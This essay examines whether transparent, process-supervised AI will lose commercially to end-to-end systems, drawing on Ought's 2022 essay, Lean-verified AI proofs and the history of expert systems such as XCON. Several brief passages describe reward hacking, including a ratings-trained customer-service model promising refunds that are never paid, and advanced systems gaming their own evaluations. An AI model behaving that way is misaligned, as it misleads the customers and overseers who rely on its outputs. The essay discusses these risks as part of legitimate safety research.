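# Will transparent, process-based AI lose commercially to end-to-end systems again?

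## What process-based and end-to-end AI are, and the argument from history

Developers can write a program's instructions themselves, or they can have the computer adjust a large set of numbers until its results improve. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. That business shrank, and software that learns from data later took over speech recognition, translation and computer vision. Some AI safety researchers now want systems whose individual steps people can read and supervise, with trained models carrying out each step. A common objection is that these systems will fail commercially for the same economic reasons that expert systems did.

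### Rules, trained models and training signals

A rule pairs a condition with an action. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, XCON, to configure its customers' computer orders. A rule for that job might be "if the order has more circuit boards than one cabinet holds, add a second cabinet." Anyone who knows the equipment can read, dispute and change that rule. But someone first has to get the rule from a specialist, then rewrite it when the cabinets change. This work is called knowledge engineering.

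A trained model is a long chain of arithmetic, with no such list inside it. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them, which are set by training rather than written by a person. Training starts from arbitrary values, runs the model on an example, measures how good the output was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the measurement. After enough repetitions, the model can translate a sentence or recognise a face, but people still can't read its weights as rules.

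The training signal is the measurement that guides those shifts. It might be the gap between the model's translation and a human one, the win or loss at the end of a game, or a customer's rating. Training strengthens whatever improves the signal, whether or not the developers wanted it. A customer-service model that learns from ratings can score well by promising refunds that the company will never pay. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

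Developers also choose whether to base the training signal on the final result alone (outcome supervision) or on each step of the work (process supervision).

### The two poles and the systems between them

The 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places every machine learning system on a spectrum from process-based to end-to-end. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote it for Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. Process-based systems consist of steps that people can understand, and each step is judged on its own merits. In end-to-end systems, which Ought calls outcome-based, training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result, regardless of what each part comes to represent.

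Suppose a system answers a question x in three stages, where f turns the question into search queries, g picks relevant passages from the results, and h summarises them. The answer is h(g(f(x))). End-to-end training adjusts f, g and h jointly to minimise the error in the final answer. Process-based training tests each stage separately, checking whether the queries are sensible, the passages relevant and the summary fair. The intermediate result g(f(x)) is then a set of passages that a person can read. Joint training doesn't guarantee readable passages, because g can output any string of numbers from which h can compute a good answer.

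Ought's main example of a process is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or harm them. They clarify the question (what kind of iron, what benefit, what would settle the decision) and search for candidate papers. For each study, they ask whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. They discard every study that fails a test and summarise the rest. If none pass, they relax the question and search again. Ought admits that this is far from a great process, but a person can check each answer without already knowing whether iron helps. Outcome supervision would require that knowledge from the start, because it involves marking the final answer right or wrong.

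The hard part is decomposition, dividing a long task into smaller steps that each make sense alone. People can then demonstrate each step and give feedback on it. Either the designer or the system can divide the task, since splitting up a task is itself a task. Having the system do it as it works matters a good deal for costs, because it may need people mainly to check the steps it proposes, whereas a rule base needs a person to write every rule.

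Ought's search engine example shows how a system can combine the two approaches. An end-to-end version turns queries and documents into lists of numbers, returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, and adjusts the whole system to get high user ratings. A process-based version starts from a written account of how a careful person would judge a result. It breaks "Is this page trustworthy?" into questions such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and trains a separate small model to answer each one. A mixed version keeps those questions, so anyone can still read the verdict on the author's expertise, but user ratings determine how much each answer counts.

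Ought expects most real systems to fall somewhere between process-based and end-to-end. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, had separate stages for searching, extracting and summarising, but it learned its search queries from ratings of the final answers. An AI business adviser could imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, then use an opaque forecast of long-term results to choose among those that look equally good.

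A system can have labelled parts and still be end-to-end. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without hand-coded rules, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how a move changes it, and a third that estimates its value and proposes moves. Training adjusts all three together, so the "position" that passes between them need not correspond to anything a chess player would recognise.

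### Four properties that people run together

Writers often use one term for several different properties. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026), for instance, includes task decomposition, oversight of intermediate steps, and transparency with error correction in its definition of process supervision. At least four properties need separating, because a product can have one and lack the others.

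Readable rules are the program the system runs. Supervised steps are parts of the work that people, or a process reward model (a model trained to score another model's steps), judged during training. Readable reasoning text is the chain of thought a language model writes on the way to its answer. Checkable output is a result that someone can test without knowing where it came from, like a completed sudoku. A system is transparent only when a person can read and check the steps that actually produced its result. Readable rules come close to guaranteeing that, at least while there are few enough of them, but the other three properties do not.

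Process-based supervision can leave most of a model's thinking opaque. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) reports that Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, meant something different by the phrase than Byrnes had assumed. In Karnofsky's version, the model thinks without access to people or the internet, then proposes one next step. Auditors judge a sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to each judged proposal. This approach, now also called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), removes the reward for manipulating the world between steps. But it still counts as process-based even if the model thinks for five hours in a way no human can follow. Byrnes considered that label close to deceptive, since a black box produces each step. Ought's version relies more on keeping the opaque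 computation inside each step small, so Byrnes doesn't address it.

Reasoning text can also be wrong even when the checkable output produced from it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, which passed the computer check even though the original argument was false.

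The same researchers compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean version published alongside it. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and derives its bound from a different series. They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but does not verify the written proof, which still needs ordinary peer review. They do not say that the written proof is wrong.

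### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with no accompanying paper. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

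Certifying the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that volunteers established: the formal statement in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis; the code compiles; the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools; and the proof is valid according to several checking programs, some written by outside programmers in other languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate runs with the same result, including one in which an independent checker checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without an error.

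Experts read only the claim, and machines checked the rest. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 supply the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read all the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

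The proof has checkable output to a degree that almost nothing else in AI can match. It has readable rules only in a thin sense. Lean's rules of inference are public and each line obeys them, but nobody can follow the argument by reading 17 million applications of them. The proof had no readable text at release. Alpöge held back a written version as unreadable, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is 60,000 pages long, after Alpöge admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 had been a joke. The checks don't show whether Anthropic used supervised steps, or anything else about how it trained Claude, but verifying the proof didn't require that information.

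Mathematicians still want the proof explained. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were. He put the Riemann proof last, behind a human-readable proof about the Euler equations and a rougher one about Navier-Stokes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), but some of the work has gone faster. By 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, still a draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims without proving them.

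The result was checked a day after it came out, and people later made the proof readable as a separate job because they wanted to understand it. A customer who needed only the theorem would have had no reason to pay for that job. There is no equivalent of Lean for the iron supplement question, a hiring decision or a thirty-year forecast. If buyers want readable steps anywhere, it should be for work like this, where nobody can easily test the answer.

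### Ought's account of the race

Ought described the competition in terms of attractors, states that systems tend to move into and then stay in. End-to-end optimisation is a strong attractor. A team starts with a sensible division of the task, tracks some overall score, and then trains the whole system to raise that score. The score improves, and the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. This happens for a simple mathematical reason, which is that joint training can reach any setting of f, g and h that separate training can. Given the same parts, enough data and a good enough training method, joint training can therefore match or beat separate training on the score it targets, though it may do worse on everything the score leaves out.

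Ought also sketched how an advanced process-based system might stay process-based. One component would suggest changes and give reasons for them, and another would evaluate the suggestions. The evaluator would reject a change to a part if the only reason for it was a higher overall score, because each part must keep a role that makes sense by itself. Ought conceded that this protection is much narrower than the pull toward end-to-end systems. It works only one system at a time, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between parts that have a clear role and parts that do not.

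Vendrov, commenting on the essay, asked why the people maintaining the system would install such an evaluator when they would be under pressure in any real deployment to train for the overall result. That objection seems right, and it means Ought's mechanism depends on an outside motive. Vendrov offered a more commercial one. A robotic arm could run on a single network trained from camera to motor, or on a general vision network joined to a general movement network through a shared description of objects. If training costs more than running the system, the second design may be far cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training the general networks. Another commenter doubted the safety benefit, arguing that engineers might predict the failures of a model trained for one known outcome better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines.

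In 2022, Ought judged that process-based systems outnumbered end-to-end ones, since most software used little machine learning and used it for small, fairly interpretable steps. But in vision and language, end-to-end systems had replaced structured ones, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson, and Ought knew of no way to make structured systems competitive again on standard tests. The leading laboratories also had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps, and they preferred research that used the first approach.

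Ought still thought either approach could win. For long-range forecasting or policy advice, data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to get, so there is little to train end-to-end systems on. Trouble with early advanced systems might persuade people to switch to process-based ones for the highest-stakes uses, if people knew how to build them by then. Future norms and laws, perhaps resembling existing rules on algorithmic transparency, might also favor process-based systems. The essay mentions law only in that one sentence, though a legal duty is one of the few things that could provide the outside motive Vendrov found missing.

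### Three ways of losing

"Losing commercially" can mean losing revenue share, with customers spending most of their money on end-to-end products. A process-based firm can lose in this sense while its own sales grow, if the rest of the market grows faster.

Losing commercially can also mean that every system at the frontier of ability is end-to-end, while process-based products still sell, perhaps profitably, in areas such as medicine or auditing. For safety researchers this is the worse kind of loss. Ought worries about powerful systems learning to game their own evaluations, and strong sales of readable tools for modest tasks would do little to prevent that.

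Alternatively, process-based AI could survive in name but lose its transparency. A vendor could keep the stages on the diagram and the running commentary on the screen, but train the whole system on final results until the stages mean as little as MuZero's "position". This change would not show up in sales figures. Detecting it would require measuring monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs.

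### The argument in four premises

The objection from history then runs as follows.

1. Transparent, hand-built AI systems lost their markets.
2. They lost because each gain had to be bought with expert labour, while learned systems gained from more data and more computing power.
3. Process-supervised AI has the same cost structure as the hand-built systems.
4. Nothing that buyers or governments demand outweighs the difference in cost and performance.

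Therefore process-supervised AI will lose commercially again.

The first two premises are about readable rules and the third is about supervised steps, so the argument depends on an analogy between the two. Specialists had to write down the knowledge in an expert system, whereas a process-supervised model gets most of its knowledge from training, and specialists supply demonstrations, judgements of steps, or a plan of the work. The analogy holds if every new task needs its own experts to write and check the steps, but it weakens if models can take over much of the specialists' work.

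Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to labour costs. Byrnes expects that once AI is capable enough for safety to matter most, process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense will carry a very large alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance that developers accept for safety. The tax might even be infinite, meaning that such a system could do nothing significant. This forecast assumes a brain-like kind of reinforcement learning, and Byrnes warns that it may not apply to language models.

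The fourth premise depends on how much performance anyone will give up for a safer method. OpenAI warned in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that any such loss may hinder the adoption of safer methods, because developers are under pressure to release their most capable model. A law could change developers' incentives in only some markets. If hospitals could buy only systems with readable steps, process-based firms would keep their revenue there, but the most capable systems elsewhere could still be end-to-end.

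## Why the expert systems industry shrank

The first premise of the argument from history is that transparent, hand-built systems lost their markets. This premise covers two events that need separate evidence. The companies that sold expert systems and the tools for building them lost heavily in 1987 and 1988. Over the next few years, many organisations also stopped using expert systems they had already built.

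### The boom in tools

Most early vendors sold shells, which are expert systems without the knowledge. A shell stores if-then rules and draws conclusions from them, but the customer has to supply the rules. The four American firms that led the business were known as the Gang of Four. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) covers them from their founding to the late 1990s.

| Firm | Founded | Money raised by 1986 | Later history |
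|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | Moved into call-centre software, went public in 1995 and spun off its expert system tools |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | Made its last profit in 1989, then moved into business planning software |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | Merged with a maker of manufacturing systems after heavy losses in 1988; profitable again by the end of 1994 |
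| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Lived mostly on custom projects until Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |

IntelliCorp's shell cost about $60,000 a copy. At first it ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold these for around $100,000 each. Lisp Machines Inc. built its early machines by hand and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983.

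Investors expected growth well beyond such numbers. General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge in 1984, and when the firm went public in March 1986, its shares sold at 81 times annualised earnings. Teknowledge's salespeople had been showing corporate buyers a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. Butler Cox (1987), a British consultancy, sought to alert senior managers to the "threats and opportunities" of expert systems and advised them on how to respond immediately.

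Forecasts made in 1986 for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts the actual figure at around $400 million. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, cites a forecast of $4 billion that also proved about ten times too high. So the vendors never had a market worth billions to lose. Sales of expert systems in 1985 came to about $74 million.

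*Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), a market study for the research firm Ovum, called 1987–88 a terrible period in which all four leading expert systems companies made losses and cut staff, and Symbolics suffered just as badly. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million.

While the best-known vendors were laying people off, the rest of the trade was in better shape, and customers were still putting new systems into use. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that American tool vendors' income rose from $87.8 million in 1988 to $104.7 million in 1989. Income from small PC tools fell, but income from tools for mainframes, the large central computers on which companies kept their main records, doubled to $22 million. It also estimated that several hundred larger expert systems were in use, along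 with several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as help desks and equipment repair. These numbers are rough. They come from a newsletter for people who built expert systems, and its editor, Paul Harmon, admitted that past estimates had usually been a little high. But Ovum also found evidence of continued adoption. It contacted 29 banks in 1988 and found working expert systems in 19. It had picked leading-edge banks, so the share is a poor guide to banking in general, but at least seven of the twelve systems it studied closely had gone into operation within the previous year.

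### What became of the systems

Gill studied how long such systems lasted, using a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial applications catalogued in 1987. In the five years to 1992, organisations abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse. About a third continued to thrive.

Gill concluded that many of the short-lived systems failed to last mainly because of managerial problems, rather than because they missed technical or economic goals. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

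Phillips describes one project that ended for the last of these reasons. SeatAdvisor, built on IntelliCorp's shell, was meant to get Northwest Orient Airlines the highest possible price for each seat. During development, the airline merged with a rival, decided the project was a distraction and stopped it.

User acceptance could fade even when an expert system worked. At American Express, the Authorizer's Assistant helped staff decide whether to approve credit card purchases, and Phillips reports that productivity savings alone gave the company an annual return of 45 to 67% on its investment. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) reports that new users, when monitored, began to consult the system's explanations often after a while. Later they stopped, presumably because they had learned all they could from them, and the paper warns that users may give up the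 whole system at that stage. This is only a possibility, but it suggests that readable reasoning may not be enough to keep customers loyal.

A catalogue of publicised systems could be biased in either direction. Companies like to talk about projects that are going well, and Phillips found that many more systems reached a prototype than went into production, so the typical expert system may have done worse than those in Gill's catalogue. But companies also hide their best systems. Software Memories' *AI memories*, whose author once earned a bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money, reports that a United Airlines speaker told a small conference in 1984 that an in-house pricing system was gaining the airline over $100 million a year. United didn't let anyone discuss the system in public again for a long time.

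Some of the systems in the catalogue may also have been trials rather than working systems. Ovum found that as late as mid-1987, financial systems described as operational were often still on trial. The survival rate of one third would also be more informative if compared with the rate for ordinary business programs of the same age, since companies drop those too when they reorganise.

So Gill's one-third figure can't be generalized to all expert systems. The sample is better evidence about causes, because these were showcase projects, and it shows that meeting technical and financial targets was not enough to keep a system in use. Publication counts look more favorable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 business systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. However, these papers show only that the systems were in use when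 they were written up.

### What the founders blamed

The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a May 2018 session in Mountain View, California, where about a dozen people who had built, sold or followed expert systems discussed why the industry had declined. After thirty years, their memories may be unreliable. In another session that the museum transcribed, Fritz Kunze of the Lisp vendor Franz thought that Symbolics went out of business in about 1987, but Cutter Information Corp. reported it in profit at the start of 1990.

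The moderator, Burton Grad, repeatedly compared expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Database vendors also sold difficult software to large companies in the 1980s, yet their industry grew to be worth many billions. A good explanation of why the expert systems industry shrank has to account for this difference as well as Gill's findings.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, blamed the difficulty of obtaining knowledge. In 1987 he asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to the United States, and was told that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oilfield company Schlumberger, suggested that the vendors' tools gave little help with this. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum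 agreed. That difficulty explains why so many customers bought a shell and never finished a system. It explains Gill's cases less well, because their builders had already entered the knowledge, unless the difficulty returned every time the knowledge changed.

Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, remembered customers switching off the advanced features of its shell because they didn't understand them. What remained was too weak to pay for itself. Thomas Haigh, a historian at the meeting, concluded that the value came from a small number of very able people, so the vendors were in effect running a service, which is hard to expand. The accounts support this. Custom work made up 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986, and all of Inference's profit from 1988 to 1990 came from its consulting unit. Denny Brown of Teknowledge said that its successful projects had needed graduates of Stanford's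 master's programme in AI.

The explanation that best fits Gill's findings is that expert systems were hard to maintain without scarce specialists. A company that relies on a few such people is in trouble when they leave, and it will struggle to hand the system to its ordinary maintenance staff. Difficulty alone can't fully explain the industry's decline, because SAP and Oracle customers also struggle to install their software and, as Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp pointed out, spend several times the purchase price getting it to work. But database vendors had converged on one standard language, SQL, and their products replaced systems that every large company already had. Expert system shells had no such standard, and most didn't replace an existing system.

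Several founders blamed management. Feigenbaum said AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Haigh was not convinced, since young technology companies in other fields had poor managers too, and somebody in databases was going to become a billionaire regardless. The "managerial" causes Gill described were in the organisations that used the systems, not the firms that sold the tools, so they don't support the founders' explanation.

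Brad Allen of Inference thought that government money had misled everyone. The United States was paying defence contractors to become expert in AI, and Allen recalled that Inference had revenue of a million dollars a month straight after its first shipment. The buyers were early adopters finding out what the technology could do, and once they knew, many decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Feigenbaum said that the vendors, which had been selling to research groups, then found that the departments running corporate computing would not accept their products. At Shell, the manager responsible thought it crazy to ask for Lisp on the company's main machine. These accounts explain the timing of the vendors' losses better than anything else the founders offered. They may also help explain some of Gill's cases, because a system that begins as a research group's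 experiment has no department responsible for it.

Harmon went furthest, saying that lasting demand had never existed. In 1990 Harmon's newsletter had promised that the next two years would be even better, but by 2018 Harmon thought the idea of every company running several expert systems had been wrong from the start, because decades had passed without the demand appearing. Harmon also argued against blaming the academics, since the firms that sold tools for PCs and mainframes were not academic and their market faded at about the same time. Lenat and Friedland both disagreed with Harmon about demand. The third of systems that Gill found had survived is evidence against the strongest form of Harmon's claim. So is a system Brown described, which Teknowledge helped build for General Motors' finance arm to spot car dealers heading for bankruptcy. Just before testing began, one dealer's bankruptcy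 cost the company $8 million. The builders ran that dealer's old accounts through the unfinished software and found that it would have given about a year's warning. But later history supports Harmon's milder claim that a few problems need a full expert system and many more need something simpler.

*AI memories* also lists technical causes: collections of rules were hard to debug and maintain, the systems could not benefit from data, and their builders assumed that experts already had the right rules in their heads. The first overlaps with Gill's managerial causes, because losing developers is fatal only when nobody else can maintain what they wrote. Gill's results are therefore compatible with the argument's second premise, that expert labour was what held these systems back.

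### Where the rules went

Many of the old vendors moved into business rules. Harmon told the meeting that they spent the 1990s working out what to do next, and that several then began selling their rule software to banks and government agencies. These customers turned their existing manuals and procedures into if-then rules that a computer could enforce. When Harmon last heard, Wells Fargo had a team of 300 people working on rules. The business supported big conferences around 2008 to 2010, and makers of software for mapping office procedures bought several of the vendors. The credit-scoring company Fair Isaac ended up owning Neuron Data, a rival of the Gang of Four.

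Harmon explained that this worked when the grander plan had not because the organisation had already written its rules down, so nobody had to interview a specialist to extract rules of thumb. Tax software, another survivor the founders mentioned, has the same advantage, since a legislature writes the rules. The pattern was visible early, when d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found, in a survey for Britain's government-backed Alvey programme, that the expert systems in operation were relatively simple and that the expensive American workstations had made very little impact on British business.

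Other rule-based systems stayed inside the organisations that used them. Smith mentioned one that managed Hong Kong's railways and another that did scheduling for the port of Singapore. NASA needed a version of Inference's shell that would run on its own computers, so it wrote a copy, called CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply. Phillips found that CLIPS was widely used by 1999.

Ordinary software absorbed much of the rest. Feigenbaum recalled teaching a day-long tutorial in the mid-1980s at which some visitors from Oracle said, by the afternoon coffee break, that they could put all this inside their own product. According to Johnson and colleagues, pessimists had predicted this absorption, but Johnson and colleagues expected a distinct industry to grow by more than 30% a year well into the 1990s. The pessimists were closer to being right on this question. Customers kept using readable rules as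 a component of other products, though these versions often lacked the full reasoning machinery of the originals.

### What expert systems lost to

Expert systems declined too early for learned models to have driven them out, though people who cite this history against process-based AI often assume otherwise. The leading vendors were in trouble by 1987, and most of Gill's systems had gone out of use by 1992. Cutter Information Corp. reported that in 1989 researchers were very interested in neural networks, the kind of trained model behind most AI today, but that there were few commercial applications.

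The competitors that took the vendors' business sold hand-written software too. By 1988 a $99 shell from Paperback Software was taking sales from Teknowledge. General-purpose workstations and PCs became fast enough to replace Lisp machines at a much lower price. Shells written in C, which corporate programmers already used, replaced those written in Lisp. Later, vendors whose tools also ran on mainframes beat those whose tools did not.

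Buyers did not turn against readable rules either. Phillips notes that users of early expert systems distrusted answers without explanations, so designers added them. Nobody in the 2018 session named transparency as a reason for the decline.

Learned models had their great successes later, in speech, translation and vision, while the Gang of Four mainly sold systems for configuring equipment, scheduling work and diagnosing faults. Direct competition was most likely in fraud detection and credit approval, because lenders hold records of millions of past cases, and a system that could learn from them would have beaten one that could not. But that competition came too late to explain why the vendors shrank.

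The first premise is therefore true of the vendors and of most of the systems that Gill traced, but not of readable rules in general. The corrected dates help process-based AI less than its supporters might hope, because they show that the industry was already shrinking when its main competition was cheaper software of the same general kind, not a better technology. Customers needed scarce specialists to build and maintain each system, and many decided it wasn't worth the trouble even though no learned alternative was available.

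## What it costs to maintain hand-written rules

The second premise of the argument from history is that hand-built systems lost because each gain required expert labour. XCON, the program that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, is a good test case because Digital relied on it through most of the 1980s and several of the people involved wrote about the work.

### How XCON chose its next step

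Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors checked every order for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. The company had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed. In December 1978 it began working with John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote a rule-based program called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

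McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) explains how the program runs. A working memory holds descriptions of the order and the partly finished layout. On every cycle, the program compares the conditions of all its rules with that memory, selects one rule whose conditions hold, and "fires" it, which means carrying out its action. The action changes the memory, so different rules may apply on the next cycle. If two rules apply and one uses all the facts that the other uses plus some more, the program prefers the more specific one, assuming that someone wrote it for that special case. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

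In plain English, one of the rules covers a module that connects terminals to the computer. Suppose the program has picked this module to place next in a box. If the module has no panel space yet and a suitable backplane (the board that modules plug into) has enough free slots, the program should check the panel space next. Anyone who assembled Digital's computers could have said whether that was right.

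### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott's first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed, too optimistically, that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Configuration experts reviewed the program's output and explained its mistakes, and each conversation usually led to several new rules. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules. About 500 of them were for special situations, twice as many as for the basic task.

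Checking the program was also slow. Before putting it into use, Digital asked six experts to examine its layouts for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. That makes about 58 hours, or nearly 350 person-hours if all six attended throughout. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of those concerned details that human configurers didn't normally work out. McDermott estimated that getting the program to this point took a little under one person-year in total.

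Digital then took about a year to learn how to maintain XCON. Polit's 1984 insider account, *R1 And Beyond*, describes a maintenance group made up mostly of engineers who were not AI specialists. None of them knew OPS4, the language the rules were written in, and they needed a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital had to repeat the process for XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff draw up orders, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. The company eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train enough people to support such programs. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

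*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| About 1981, when Digital's staff took over | about 1,000 | Polit |
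| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

*Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z*, a later paper on configuration software, gives 17,000 rules and 31,000 components for 1989. XCON alone may not have grown that fast. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of Digital's team, covers a group of configuration programs, and the 17,000 rules could be the total for that group.

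### Did upkeep make XCON unprofitable?

Sources give two figures for XCON's yearly savings. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and a Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, both give $25 million. The Middlesex page adds that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was 95 to 98% accurate. According to teaching material from the University of Auckland, Digital itself claimed savings of around $40 million a year, after spending many millions on development. The two figures may refer to different years or to different sets of programs. Neither is likely to be independent of Digital, since only the company knew what a wrong order cost it. The lower figure is safer to use here because it makes the test harder for XCON to pass.

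If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, that is 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. If each change takes four hours, including finding out what a new component requires, the total is 12,400 hours, a year's work for about seven people. Assuming salary and overheads of $100,000 per person, they would cost $700,000 a year, under 3% of the savings.

That estimate could easily be too low. XCON also gained about 1,200 rules a year between 1984 and 1987, and if these came on top of the changes, the team would need about ten people. The four-hour figure also excludes time to check whether a changed rule disrupts others. If checking raised the average to two days per change, the original 3,100 changes would need 28 people and cost $2.8 million, or 11% of the savings. Maintenance would use up the whole $25 million only if each change took about 145 hours, nearly a month of one person's time.

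So upkeep almost certainly did not make XCON unprofitable. Recorded costs for a much smaller system give a similar ratio. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* gives the accounts of a program that diagnosed faults in a coating plant belonging to ICL, a British computer maker. The program cost £30,000 to build and about £5,000 a year to maintain, at one to three days' work a month. It saved £100,000 a year in lost production and another £40,000 of the plant expert's time. Maintenance therefore cost less than 4% of what the program saved, though people seldom publish the accounts of systems that lost money.

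The cost of delays was probably a bigger reason for Digital's rewrite than the maintainers' wages. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a rival kind of program at AT&T, point out in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that the people maintaining a configurator do not control when changes come. If the rules for a new product are late, customers can't place valid orders for it, and the delay can cost far more than the maintainers' pay. Twelve changes a day is only an average, and a product launch might bring hundreds at once. Digital couldn't add maintainers at short notice, because a new one needed about a year of training. Gill's survey of abandoned systems similarly found that losing the developers could end a system that had met its financial targets.

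### Readable one by one, unreadable together

McDermott expected maintenance to be easy because each rule defines the situations it applies to, so a new rule should fire when it is relevant and otherwise have no effect. This works well for a few hundred rules, but a rule's behavior also depends on the other rules, which determine what is in working memory when it is considered and whether a more specific rule fires first.

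In an invented example, an old rule puts any unplaced disk drive into the first cabinet with room. A maintainer adds a rule that puts an unplaced drive into the second cabinet if the first has room but already holds a tape unit. The new rule uses more facts, so the system chooses it whenever both apply. The text of the old rule hasn't changed, and someone reading it would still think it covered every unplaced drive. A third rule that depends on the second cabinet being empty may now go wrong, even though nobody has edited it.

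With n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might interact in this way. That is about 281,000 pairs for 750 rules and 19.2 million for 6,200, so the number of pairs grew nearly seventyfold while the number of rules grew roughly eightfold. Most pairs never interact, because McDermott had sorted the rules by subtask, but a maintainer has to know which ones do.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and trace much of the difficulty to missing information about what each rule was for. A condition may be there because the equipment requires it, or only because the author wanted the rule to run after another one, and the rule doesn't show which. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, had the same problem. One of its rules excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Any doctor can read that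 rule, but the program didn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A maintainer who didn't know the reason could not tell when an exception would be safe.

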